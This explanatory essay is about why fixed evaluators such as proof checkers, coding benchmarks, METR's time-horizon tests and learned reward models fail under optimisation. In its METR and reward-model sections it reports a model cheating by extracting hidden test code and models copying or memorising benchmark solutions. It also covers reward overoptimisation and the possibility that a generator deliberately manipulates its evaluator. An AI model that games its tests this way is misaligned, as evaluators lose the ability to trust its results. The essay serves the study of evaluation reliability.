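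A formal proof of the right statement may still use a different argument from the paper it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports such a mismatch in OpenAI's solution to a prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is true, but the paper's argument remains unchecked.

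People may also disagree about what a correct statement achieves. OpenAI says it has proved that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which is part of another prize problem, from particle physics. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the problem's official description excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless further properties of the theory are also established. If the objection is right, this part of the problem would still be open even if the proof were flawless. No checker can resolve that disagreement, because it is about what counts as a solution.

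### Soundness and completeness

We want an evaluator that accepts or declines outputs to be what logicians call sound and complete. It is sound if everything it accepts is good, and complete if it accepts everything good. Either property is easy to get alone, because an evaluator that declines everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

Lean is a sound evaluator of formal proofs if its kernel has no bugs, and selecting the proofs it accepts doesn't make it less sound. In the example of the 1,000 melodies, keeping only the top scorers raised the share of bad ones from 1% to half. But if a generator writes a billion attempted proofs and keeps only those that a sound checker accepts, every proof it keeps is valid. A generator optimized to get proofs accepted could still exploit a badly written theorem statement or a bug in the kernel, much as a program can exploit faulty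 software tests.

Lean is also complete in one sense, since it can accept any valid proof written in its language, given enough time and memory. But people often want to answer a question without having a proof, such as whether a program will ever crash. For many such questions, no fixed evaluator can be both sound and complete.

### Halting and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every program and input.

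Suppose a program H could always tell whether any program halts on a given input. We could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program p and uses H to predict whether p would halt when given its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if H predicts that p halts and halting if H predicts that p runs forever. If we give D its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H predicts it will do. H is therefore wrong about D, so a program like H cannot exist.

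Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. One such property is eventually playing the tune C E G A G E D C. For any program p, we can write a new program that runs p silently and then plays the tune, so it plays the tune exactly when p halts. A judge that could always tell whether a program will ever play the tune could therefore solve the halting problem.

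The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but it leaves many useful checks possible. It doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as how many loops it contains. A judge can also find out what a program does in its first 1,000 steps by running it that long, and someone may still be able to prove that a particular program halts.

These results also don't show that a fixed evaluator of short melodies must fail. There are infinitely many programs, but only finitely many melodies of up to 16 notes on a piano, if we ignore rhythm. A very long table could list the right verdict on each melody, if someone had already decided what those verdicts were.

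Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating ordinary mathematical writing into Lean faces an even stronger limit. Mathematicians rank unsolvable problems by how much extra help a computer would need to solve them. The halting problem is on the first level of the scale the paper uses, and the researchers argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical texts lies beyond every finite level. This limit too applies to a method that would work on all texts, so a mathematician can still often resolve an ambiguous sentence in one paper by asking its author what it means.

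### Is it easier to check than to produce?

A sudoku solution is easier to check than to find. Sudoku belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are much harder to solve than to check. This doesn't show that checking is easy in general, because NP includes only problems with a quick check.

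People who work on AI alignment have argued about whether such a limit exists, and the halting problem is a simple example of one. Writing a program that halts is easy, since one line that prints "hello" will do, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts. The difficulty is mostly with programs that don't halt. We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but if it is still running after a year, we may not know whether it will ever stop.

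One reply is that the comparison is unfair, because the producer can choose an easy case while the judge has to handle every case. A judge who has delegated some work is usually in a better position. If she can't tell whether a program halts, she can reject it and ask for a simpler one or for a proof that it halts. A proof can make checking much faster. For example, a computer can easily multiply two very large primes, but nobody knows a fast general way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also supplies the factors, the check takes moments.

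Refusal protects the judge from work she finds confusing, but not from work that looks clear and contains a hidden fault. In software security, for example, someone can prove that a hole exists by breaking in, but a reviewer who wants to show that there are no holes has to rule out every possible attack. The optimists answer that a second system could point out faults, so that the judge would only need to check the reported faults. Debate between AI systems is one way to do this. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often a capable generator could produce faults that other systems would miss, or that a judge would fail to recognise even when shown them. The halting problem can't settle how common such faults are.

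In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei claims that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this the "verifier's law" and lists five conditions that make training easier. Lean proofs meet most of them, but melodies do not.

| Wei's condition | Proof in Lean | Short melody |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what is good | yes, given a formal statement | often not |
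| A check takes seconds | often, but not for huge proofs | roughly, for one listener |
| Many checks can run at once | yes | only with many listeners |
| The verdict closely tracks quality | yes, for validity | loosely |
| Solutions can be ranked | no, they pass or fail | roughly |

Huge proofs can be slow to check and need a lot of computing resources. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

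Wei recognises that some work takes longer to check than to produce. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Preparation can sometimes make checking easier, as when someone writes an answer key for a mathematics competition or a good set of tests for a program.

As evidence for his law, Wei points out that AI systems have solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of these were easy to verify. He also notes that benchmarks without the first four properties would have difficulty becoming popular. The solved benchmarks are therefore a selected group, and give little information about how well AI systems do on tasks that are hard to verify.

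### Every sound acceptor misses something

Running a program can confirm that it halts, but not that it will run forever. Questions like whether a program runs forever lead to a more precise limit on what fixed evaluators can judge.

We can give every program a number. An acceptor is a program that reads a number and either accepts it by halting or declines it by running forever. We can turn any evaluator that answers yes or no into an acceptor by making it loop forever instead of answering no.

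Let N be the set of all programs that run forever when given their own number as input. It is the complement of the halting set, which contains the programs that halt on their own number. Take any sound acceptor for N, meaning one that accepts only members of N, and let a be its number.

1. Suppose the acceptor accepts a. Accepting means halting, so program a halts on its own number and is not in N.
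2. The acceptor has then accepted something outside N, which is impossible because it is sound. So it doesn't accept a.
3. Not accepting means running forever, so program a runs forever on its own number. Therefore a is in N.

We used the acceptor's own description to find a member of N that it misses, so no sound acceptor for N can be complete.

Logicians call a set like N productive. A set P is productive if there is a computable function f such that, whenever program e accepts only members of P, f(e) is a member of P that program e doesn't accept. For N, f returns e. A set is creative if it has a sound and complete acceptor and its complement is productive. The halting set is creative, because we can accept its members by running each program on its own number and waiting for it to halt. Emil Post introduced the term "creative" in 1944. It doesn't imply that the set's members are creative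 in Boden's sense.

A more concrete acceptor takes a number x, goes through every possible Lean proof in order of length, and halts if it finds a proof that program x runs forever on its own number. If everything Lean can prove about halting is true, this acceptor is sound. By the argument above, it then runs forever on its own number, and Lean can't prove that it does. We can conclude that it runs forever, but only by assuming that what Lean proves about halting is true. This is closely related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements neither proved nor disproved.

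### How much does an evaluator lose?

Under the theorem, a sound evaluator must miss some good outputs, but it never has to accept a bad one. A company could use a sound acceptor to approve software forever without approving a faulty program, as long as it was willing to turn away some good ones. If the good programs formed a productive set, an acceptor that approved all of them would also have to approve some bad ones.

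Many properties that people want from software have this form. One example is never deleting a user's files. For any program p, we can write another that runs p on p's own number and then deletes the files. This new program is harmless only if p is in N, so an acceptor that accepted exactly the harmless programs would give us a sound and complete acceptor for N. Therefore, no fixed rule can accept every harmless program without also accepting a harmful one.

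The theorem doesn't establish how many useful programs an acceptor will miss. The one in the proof is an odd self-referential case that is unlikely to come up in practice. But whether a program belongs to N can also depend on a hard mathematical question. For example, a program can ignore its input and search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It runs forever only if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture. The Riemann Hypothesis can also be written as a search for a counterexample, so Alpöge's proof, if correct, establishes that one such search never ends. A fixed checker can settle individual questions like these when someone supplies a proof, even though no fixed procedure can settle all of them.

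This is a rigorous version of the claim that every fixed evaluator misses something good, but it doesn't support the argument about transformational work. The definition of N never changes, and the missed program need not be new or surprising. The argument about art relied on standards that change with the kind of work or the audience. If nobody has defined which melodies are good, there is no set of good melodies for the theorem to apply to.

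### Automatic revision

Adding the missed program to the acceptor's list creates a new program with a new number, and if this revised acceptor is sound, it misses that number instead. We could automate the repair with a computable rule that produces a series of sound acceptors, each of which accepts what the previous one missed.

The series has the same limit. A single program can run every version in turn, giving each a little more time on every round, and accept a number as soon as any version accepts it. This program is sound because every version is sound, so it too misses its own number. An adaptive evaluator that follows a computable rule and receives no outside information therefore has the same limit as a fixed one. Adding a second program doesn't remove the limit, because the two together form one larger program.

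The argument assumes that acceptance is final. If the evaluator can withdraw its verdicts, it can start by accepting every program as a member of N, run each one on its own number, and withdraw its acceptance if the program halts. Every verdict will eventually be right, but no user can always tell whether an acceptance will later be withdrawn.

Information from outside can also take an evaluator beyond the limit set by the theorem. A mathematician might supply a new axiom, or an experiment might provide a measurement that the program could not have calculated. Jennings's imaginary program, which revises its standards as it learns critics' opinions, receives this kind of information. But the information has to be right. If someone mistakenly adds a program that eventually halts to the accepted list, the evaluator will accept a bad output that the original acceptor would have declined.

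## How have fixed tests failed as AI systems improved?

Most fixed evaluators of AI systems are less dependable than a proof checker. Developers usually measure a language model with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Faults in a benchmark matter more as models improve, because they can account for a larger share of the remaining failures. Suppose 82 of a benchmark's 500 tasks have a fault that makes correct solutions fail. The faults can cause at most 82 of the 400 failures of a model that passes 100 tasks, but they may cause as many as 82 of the 100 failures of a model that passes 400.

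These numbers are close to the real ones for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that many AI companies used to report programming ability from 2024 until early 2026.

### Tests written around one solution

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from problems that programmers had already fixed in open-source Python projects. The model receives the original problem report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. The benchmark then runs unit tests, which are short programs that run one part of the software and compare the result with what a programmer expected. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that the rest of the software still works. The model doesn't receive the tests, and its changed code must pass all of them.

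The tests come from the same code change as the original fix, so they may depend on choices that only its author made. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. Someone had reported that the diagrams left out type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function called get_annotation, and the test file imports it by name, but the report of the problem doesn't mention that name. A model could correct the diagrams in another way and still fail, because Python stops with an error at the import line before comparing any diagrams.

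The import worked in the original project, where the function existed. It became a problem when the benchmark's makers used the same tests to judge every possible fix.

OpenAI had tried to remove such tasks. In 2024 it had experts review 1,699 problems from an earlier version of the benchmark, three to a problem, and kept 500. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the tests were causing the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six engineers audit each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs.

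The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a valid fix need not have, as with get_annotation. In another 18.8%, they checked for things that weren't in the task description. One of these tasks came from SymPy, an algebra library, where a programmer had fixed three bugs in one function at once. The task describes only one of them, a missing solution to a type of equation, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two.

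The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark because the 138 audited tasks were not a random sample. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the full 500, but the true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

OpenAI also found that some of the answers were in the models' training data, because the projects are public and developers train models on public code. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about the tasks, all three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or descriptions. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the project had introduced that parameter around version 4.1.

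A programmer who solves the problem independently can fail such a test, while a model that remembers the original answer can pass. A rising score may then reflect better memory of the benchmark more than better programming. OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### The replacement had faults in both directions

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, but they also come from the histories of real projects. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither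 review covered tasks the filter hadn't flagged.

Many of the faults were of the same kinds as those in SWE-bench Verified. Others had the opposite effect, because the tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. This was the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, or about 69, while the agents chose it for 4.1%.

The pass rate suggests that models were passing broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but if the engineers were right, at most 482 tasks were sound. The best model must therefore have passed at least 105 of the tasks they considered broken. Some of these passes could be due to tests that covered too little. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered what an unreasonable test required. Models may also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI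 coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

OpenAI says programmers wrote the reports and tests to help them work together, often over a long discussion, so they don't always make a fair, self-contained exam. It withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

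### Mistakes in the answer key

FrontierMath avoids one weakness of these programming tests by accepting any method of solution. It consists of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number or a formula. The model submits a short piece of code that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. The accuracy of the scoring then depends on whether each problem is well posed and its reference answer is right.

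On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid. It released a corrected set on 12 June, after a human review. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

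Epoch's list of changes doesn't separate wrong reference answers from badly stated problems, though the reference site systems-analysis.ru describes changes to both the problem statements and the way answers are checked. If the reference answer is wrong, every model that solves the problem gets zero, and a model can score only by giving the same wrong answer. If the statement leaves out an assumption, several answers may be defensible, and a model has to guess which one the author meant.

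Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's own posts, reports that scores rose on the corrected set while the rankings stayed broadly similar. This is what we would expect if the errors affected all the models about equally. For example, suppose the answer key is wrong on a tenth of the problems, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. A model that solves 80% would then score 72%, and a model that solves 60% would score 54%. The order is still right, but both scores are too low, and even a model that solved every problem correctly would score only 90%. Errors concentrated in the hardest problems would distort the ranking more, because the strongest model would lose points that weaker models could not have earned anyway.

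Such errors are hard to find because few people can check the work. Epoch estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest ones take several days. As models become able to solve the problems, they can also help check the answer key. OpenAI likewise used models to inspect SWE-bench Pro.

### Running out of hard tasks

A benchmark with a correct answer key can still become saturated, like the melody checklist. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has had this problem with its time-horizon measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a predicted 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

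METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take, or estimates the time if it has no reliable measurement. It runs a model on each task several times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and β at 1, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on a 3-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 20% on a 48-hour task.

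METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so it needs tasks that the model can complete and plenty that it can't. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks, ran from 5 to 66 hours. On 8 May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

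Near the top of the range, the time-horizon estimate depends heavily on choices that have little to do with long tasks. In a statistical analysis from March, METR (2026) altered Opus 4.6's record so that it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because a few careless failures on very short tasks force the fitted curve to slope gently, and with few hard tasks to constrain it, a gentle curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can stay high for longer and then drop steeply, reaching 50% at a shorter task length.

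In the same analysis, leaving out the tasks METR had made public, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few tasks on which the model did unusually well. The high scores seemed legitimate, and when METR asked, Anthropic, the model's developer, said it had not trained on the public tasks.

Human time may also be a poor scale for difficulty. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of its time estimates are within a factor of four of the true times, so individual estimates could be far off. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the AI systems. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours,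 although each is a tenfold increase.

METR responded to the saturation by adding harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports results from a revised set of evaluations, which included tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones.

### How should a test score cheating?

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software, so adding more long tasks would not by itself have settled the results. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that would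 reveal information about the hidden tests.

METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if we count cheating as failure, 70% if we count it as success, and 50% if we discard those attempts. Differences like these on long tasks can move the fitted curve a lot when the suite has so few long tasks.

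Counting cheating as failure makes sense if we want to know how often the model does the work it was given. But it may underestimate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the loophole had been closed. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it avoided. Discarding the attempts where the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

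Even when the makers of a test choose a rule in advance, as METR did, it may not measure what they want to know about a new model. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of its rivals based on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI progress.

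The figures also depend on which cheating attempts METR catches. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find them, and the standard calculation counts any it misses as successes. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often models cheat. Two careful groups could therefore get very different horizons for the same model on the same tasks.

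### Where fixed scores have worked

In other tasks, a fixed score has guided a search to results nobody had found before and then confirmed them. For example, in AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models propose changes to a program, and a fixed evaluator runs and scores each new version. High-scoring versions become the starting points for further changes.

Mathematicians have long asked how many equal spheres can touch a central one of the same size. In two dimensions the answer is six, as with six pennies placed around a seventh. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while the best known at the time had 592.

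Checking the arrangement is much simpler than finding it. If every sphere has a radius of 1, each outer centre must be exactly 2 units from the middle, and any two outer centres must be at least 2 units apart. A computer can quickly check all 175,528 pairs among the 593 spheres. The same rule would work for the pennies, and it applies whether or not the new arrangement resembles earlier ones.

The check may still miss a tiny overlap between two spheres if the program rounds distances, and a search for high scores might well find an arrangement that exploits this error. DeepMind's researchers used an equivalent test on whole-number coordinates, which a computer can run without rounding.

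AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, while applying a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Anyone can expand the new formulas to confirm that they give the right product, and count the multiplications. An old standard could therefore be used to show that a new method was better, much as the count of isomers could for benzene. But this standard measures only the number of multiplications, and a method that uses fewer isn't necessarily faster on a real computer.

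In both tasks, people can state what they want without describing any particular solution. The rule about spheres has no equivalent of get_annotation. The check also covers the whole requirement, so an incomplete answer can't pass, and it needs no answer key that an expert might get wrong. The score can also register results better than any its makers have seen. An arrangement of 594 spheres would score higher than one of 593 without a new test. Since the result is a list of numbers or formulas, other people can check it on their own computers, where the program that produced it can't interfere.

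The score can be used to confirm an improvement, but proving that no further improvement is possible is a separate and often much harder problem. For example, a valid arrangement of 593 spheres doesn't show that 594 is impossible.

Most work that people want from AI systems has few of these properties. For its original suite, METR chose tasks that a computer could check for success, and it acknowledges that they are cleaner than most paid work. In follow-up research, it found that AI performance dropped substantially when it scored the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. METR's November evaluations include tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains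 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review.

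## What happens when a system is optimised against a learned reward model?

For many tasks, nobody can write a check as exact as the one for touching spheres, so developers often optimise a generator against a reward model instead. Quality typically rises for a while, then levels off or falls even as the score keeps rising. People had often noticed this overoptimisation before 2022, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it carefully, and most later work builds on their experiment.

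### A large reward model in place of people

The reward model that stood in for people had 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system for following instructions. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The large reward model scored both answers, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They did this for 100,000 pairs and kept a tenth of them for testing.
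3. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
4. They optimised a generator against each smaller model, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the large model.

The smaller model's score is the proxy score, and the large model's is the reference score. The large model supplied every label, so any gap between the two scores comes from what the smaller model failed to learn.

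One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer a small reward model (12 million parameters) ranked highest as the number of candidates grew.

| Number of answers | Highest-scoring answer | Proxy score | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
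| 3,000 | a bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The small model picked the right answer from ten candidates but picked a tornado from a hundred. The error didn't show in the proxy score, which can't fall as candidates are added because the method always keeps the highest-scoring one. The large model can be wrong too, since it scored the pothole above the sponge. This kind of experiment can measure how far a proxy departs from its reference, but not how far either departs from what people want.

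### The two curves

Results for a single question jump about, but the averages over many questions followed smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original one, and let R be the gain in reference score. Gao and colleagues fitted one formula for each method:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

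Here α sets how steeply the reference score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The researchers fitted both separately for each method.

The values α = 1 and β = 0.25 illustrate how the first curve behaves, but they don't come from the experiment.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Samples needed (n) | Gain in reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
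| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2 here, and falls to zero at twice that distance. Six samples give three quarters of the maximum gain. The curve is fairly flat near the peak, so any n between about 25 and 1,400 gives a gain within 7% of the maximum.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. In terms of KL divergence, which is d squared, best-of-n sampling loses its whole gain at 4 times the divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope approaches infinity.

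Neither formula comes from a theory. The researchers tried several shapes and kept the ones that fitted the data, which is easy to do after the fact. But they did test the best-of-n formula properly, by choosing it using results up to n = 1,000 and then running the experiment up to n = 60,000, where its predictions held up well.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so optimisation could go further and reach a higher peak before quality fell. More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Using four times as many different comparisons helped a good deal, but training on the same ones four times didn't.

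The reference score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although the larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence about much larger generators.

### Why the reference score falls

Some of the gap between the two scores arises because optimisation favours outputs that the reward model overrates. But random errors that follow a bell curve and are unrelated to quality would only slow the improvement, so they can't explain the fall.

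Gao and colleagues mainly suspect that optimisation takes the generator outside the reward model's training distribution, the range of outputs it learned from. Suppose the training answers are between 50 and 300 words long, and people usually preferred the longer ones. The reward model may learn that longer is better, which is a fair summary of those comparisons. But it has no examples showing that a 3,000-word answer is tiresome, so a generator optimised against it may write one. The researchers had seen optimised models give very long answers where a short one would have been better. They expected the move outside the training distribution to account for most of β, though they didn't run an experiment to isolate its effect.

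A reward model can also overrate a feature among ordinary answers. For example, longer answers may have done well in training because people who know more have more to write. Length then correlates with quality without causing it, and a generator can raise its score by padding a 100-word answer to 200 words, which is still well within the range of lengths seen in training. Wang and colleagues suggest that a politer tone and tidier formatting work the same way. These features are easy to measure, and easier to produce than better reasoning.

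These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies. More comparisons of the same kind should reduce random error, but they won't teach the reward model to score a 3,000-word answer correctly if none of them includes an answer that long. To correct an overrated feature, developers need comparisons that separate it from quality, such as a short, informative answer paired with a long, padded one.

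A generator might also manipulate its evaluator deliberately. Gao and colleagues didn't think their models could do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. The warning matters more now that METR has found GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden information about its tests.

### Rare errors that are very large

Developers penalise a generator's KL divergence from its starting point partly because they expect the reward model to make only small errors near that point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if very large errors are not rare enough.

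Their result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Bell curves are light-tailed, while returns on financial investments are a well-known heavy-tailed case.

Suppose the probability that the reward model overrates an answer by more than x points is 1/x³, a heavy tail. The model then overrates about one answer in a million by more than 100 points. If the generator learns to write such answers one time in a hundred, they add at least one point to its average score. The table shows how much KL divergence this takes, and compares it with a light tail in which the probability of exceeding x is e^(−x).

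| Size of error | New chance of such an answer | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| over 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| over 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

Every row adds at least a point to the average score. With the heavy tail, the generator can do this with almost no KL divergence by exploiting rarer and larger errors. It writes as before nearly all the time, so its average quality hardly changes. With the light tail, the divergence stays close to one nat, and a penalty on it can outweigh the gain in score.

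Kwa and colleagues proved that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, there is always a generator with an enormous average score and a KL divergence close to zero but no real improvement. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a generator. Capping the reward would rule it out, but can do harm where extreme outcomes are real. For example, capped rewards would give a trading program no incentive to avoid a huge loss.

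The researchers also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then expected quality grows without limit as the penalty gets weaker.

Independence is a strong assumption, as one of their examples shows. Let quality follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the reward model scores answers without error if their quality is more than one standard deviation from the average in either direction. For the ordinary answers in between, its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, among answers scoring 4 or more, ordinary ones with large positive errors outnumber excellent ones by more than 500 to one. Raising the threshold makes the imbalance worse.

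The researchers examined two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which kind of tail real reward models have. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers written by a chat model looked roughly like a bell curve. They then searched for strings that the larger model overrated. Producing the best string they found 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Their search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so they couldn't rule out larger errors elsewhere.

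Light tails make it harder to explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality were not independent, because answers that the reward model greatly overrates tend to have features people dislike. This fits the example of the 3,000-word answer, whose length makes it both overrated and worse. They also mention the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the public ones don't.

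### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

The best-known way to train a generator directly on people's choices is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses the fact that a generator maximises a reward r minus a KL penalty of strength λ by multiplying each output's original probability by e^(r/λ) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The reward implied by a change in an output's probability is therefore λ times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, plus a constant for the prompt. DPO adjusts the generator until the answers people chose have higher implied rewards than the ones they rejected.

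In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether training without a separate reward model to exploit avoids overoptimisation. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven penalty strengths each. Their reference score was the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the ones in the dataset.

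The score again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning matched the results well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula. The evidence for a rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for either formula.

The smallest model began to overoptimise almost at once, while the largest overoptimised less. In DPO the generator also serves as the reward model, so this agrees with the earlier finding that larger reward models withstand more optimisation. IPO, a related method, was less prone to overoptimisation than DPO.

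Length explained part of the overoptimisation, and the implied rewards of smaller models followed length more closely than those of larger ones. But correcting for length didn't stop the models from overoptimising, and may have made it worse, so they must have been exploiting other features as well.

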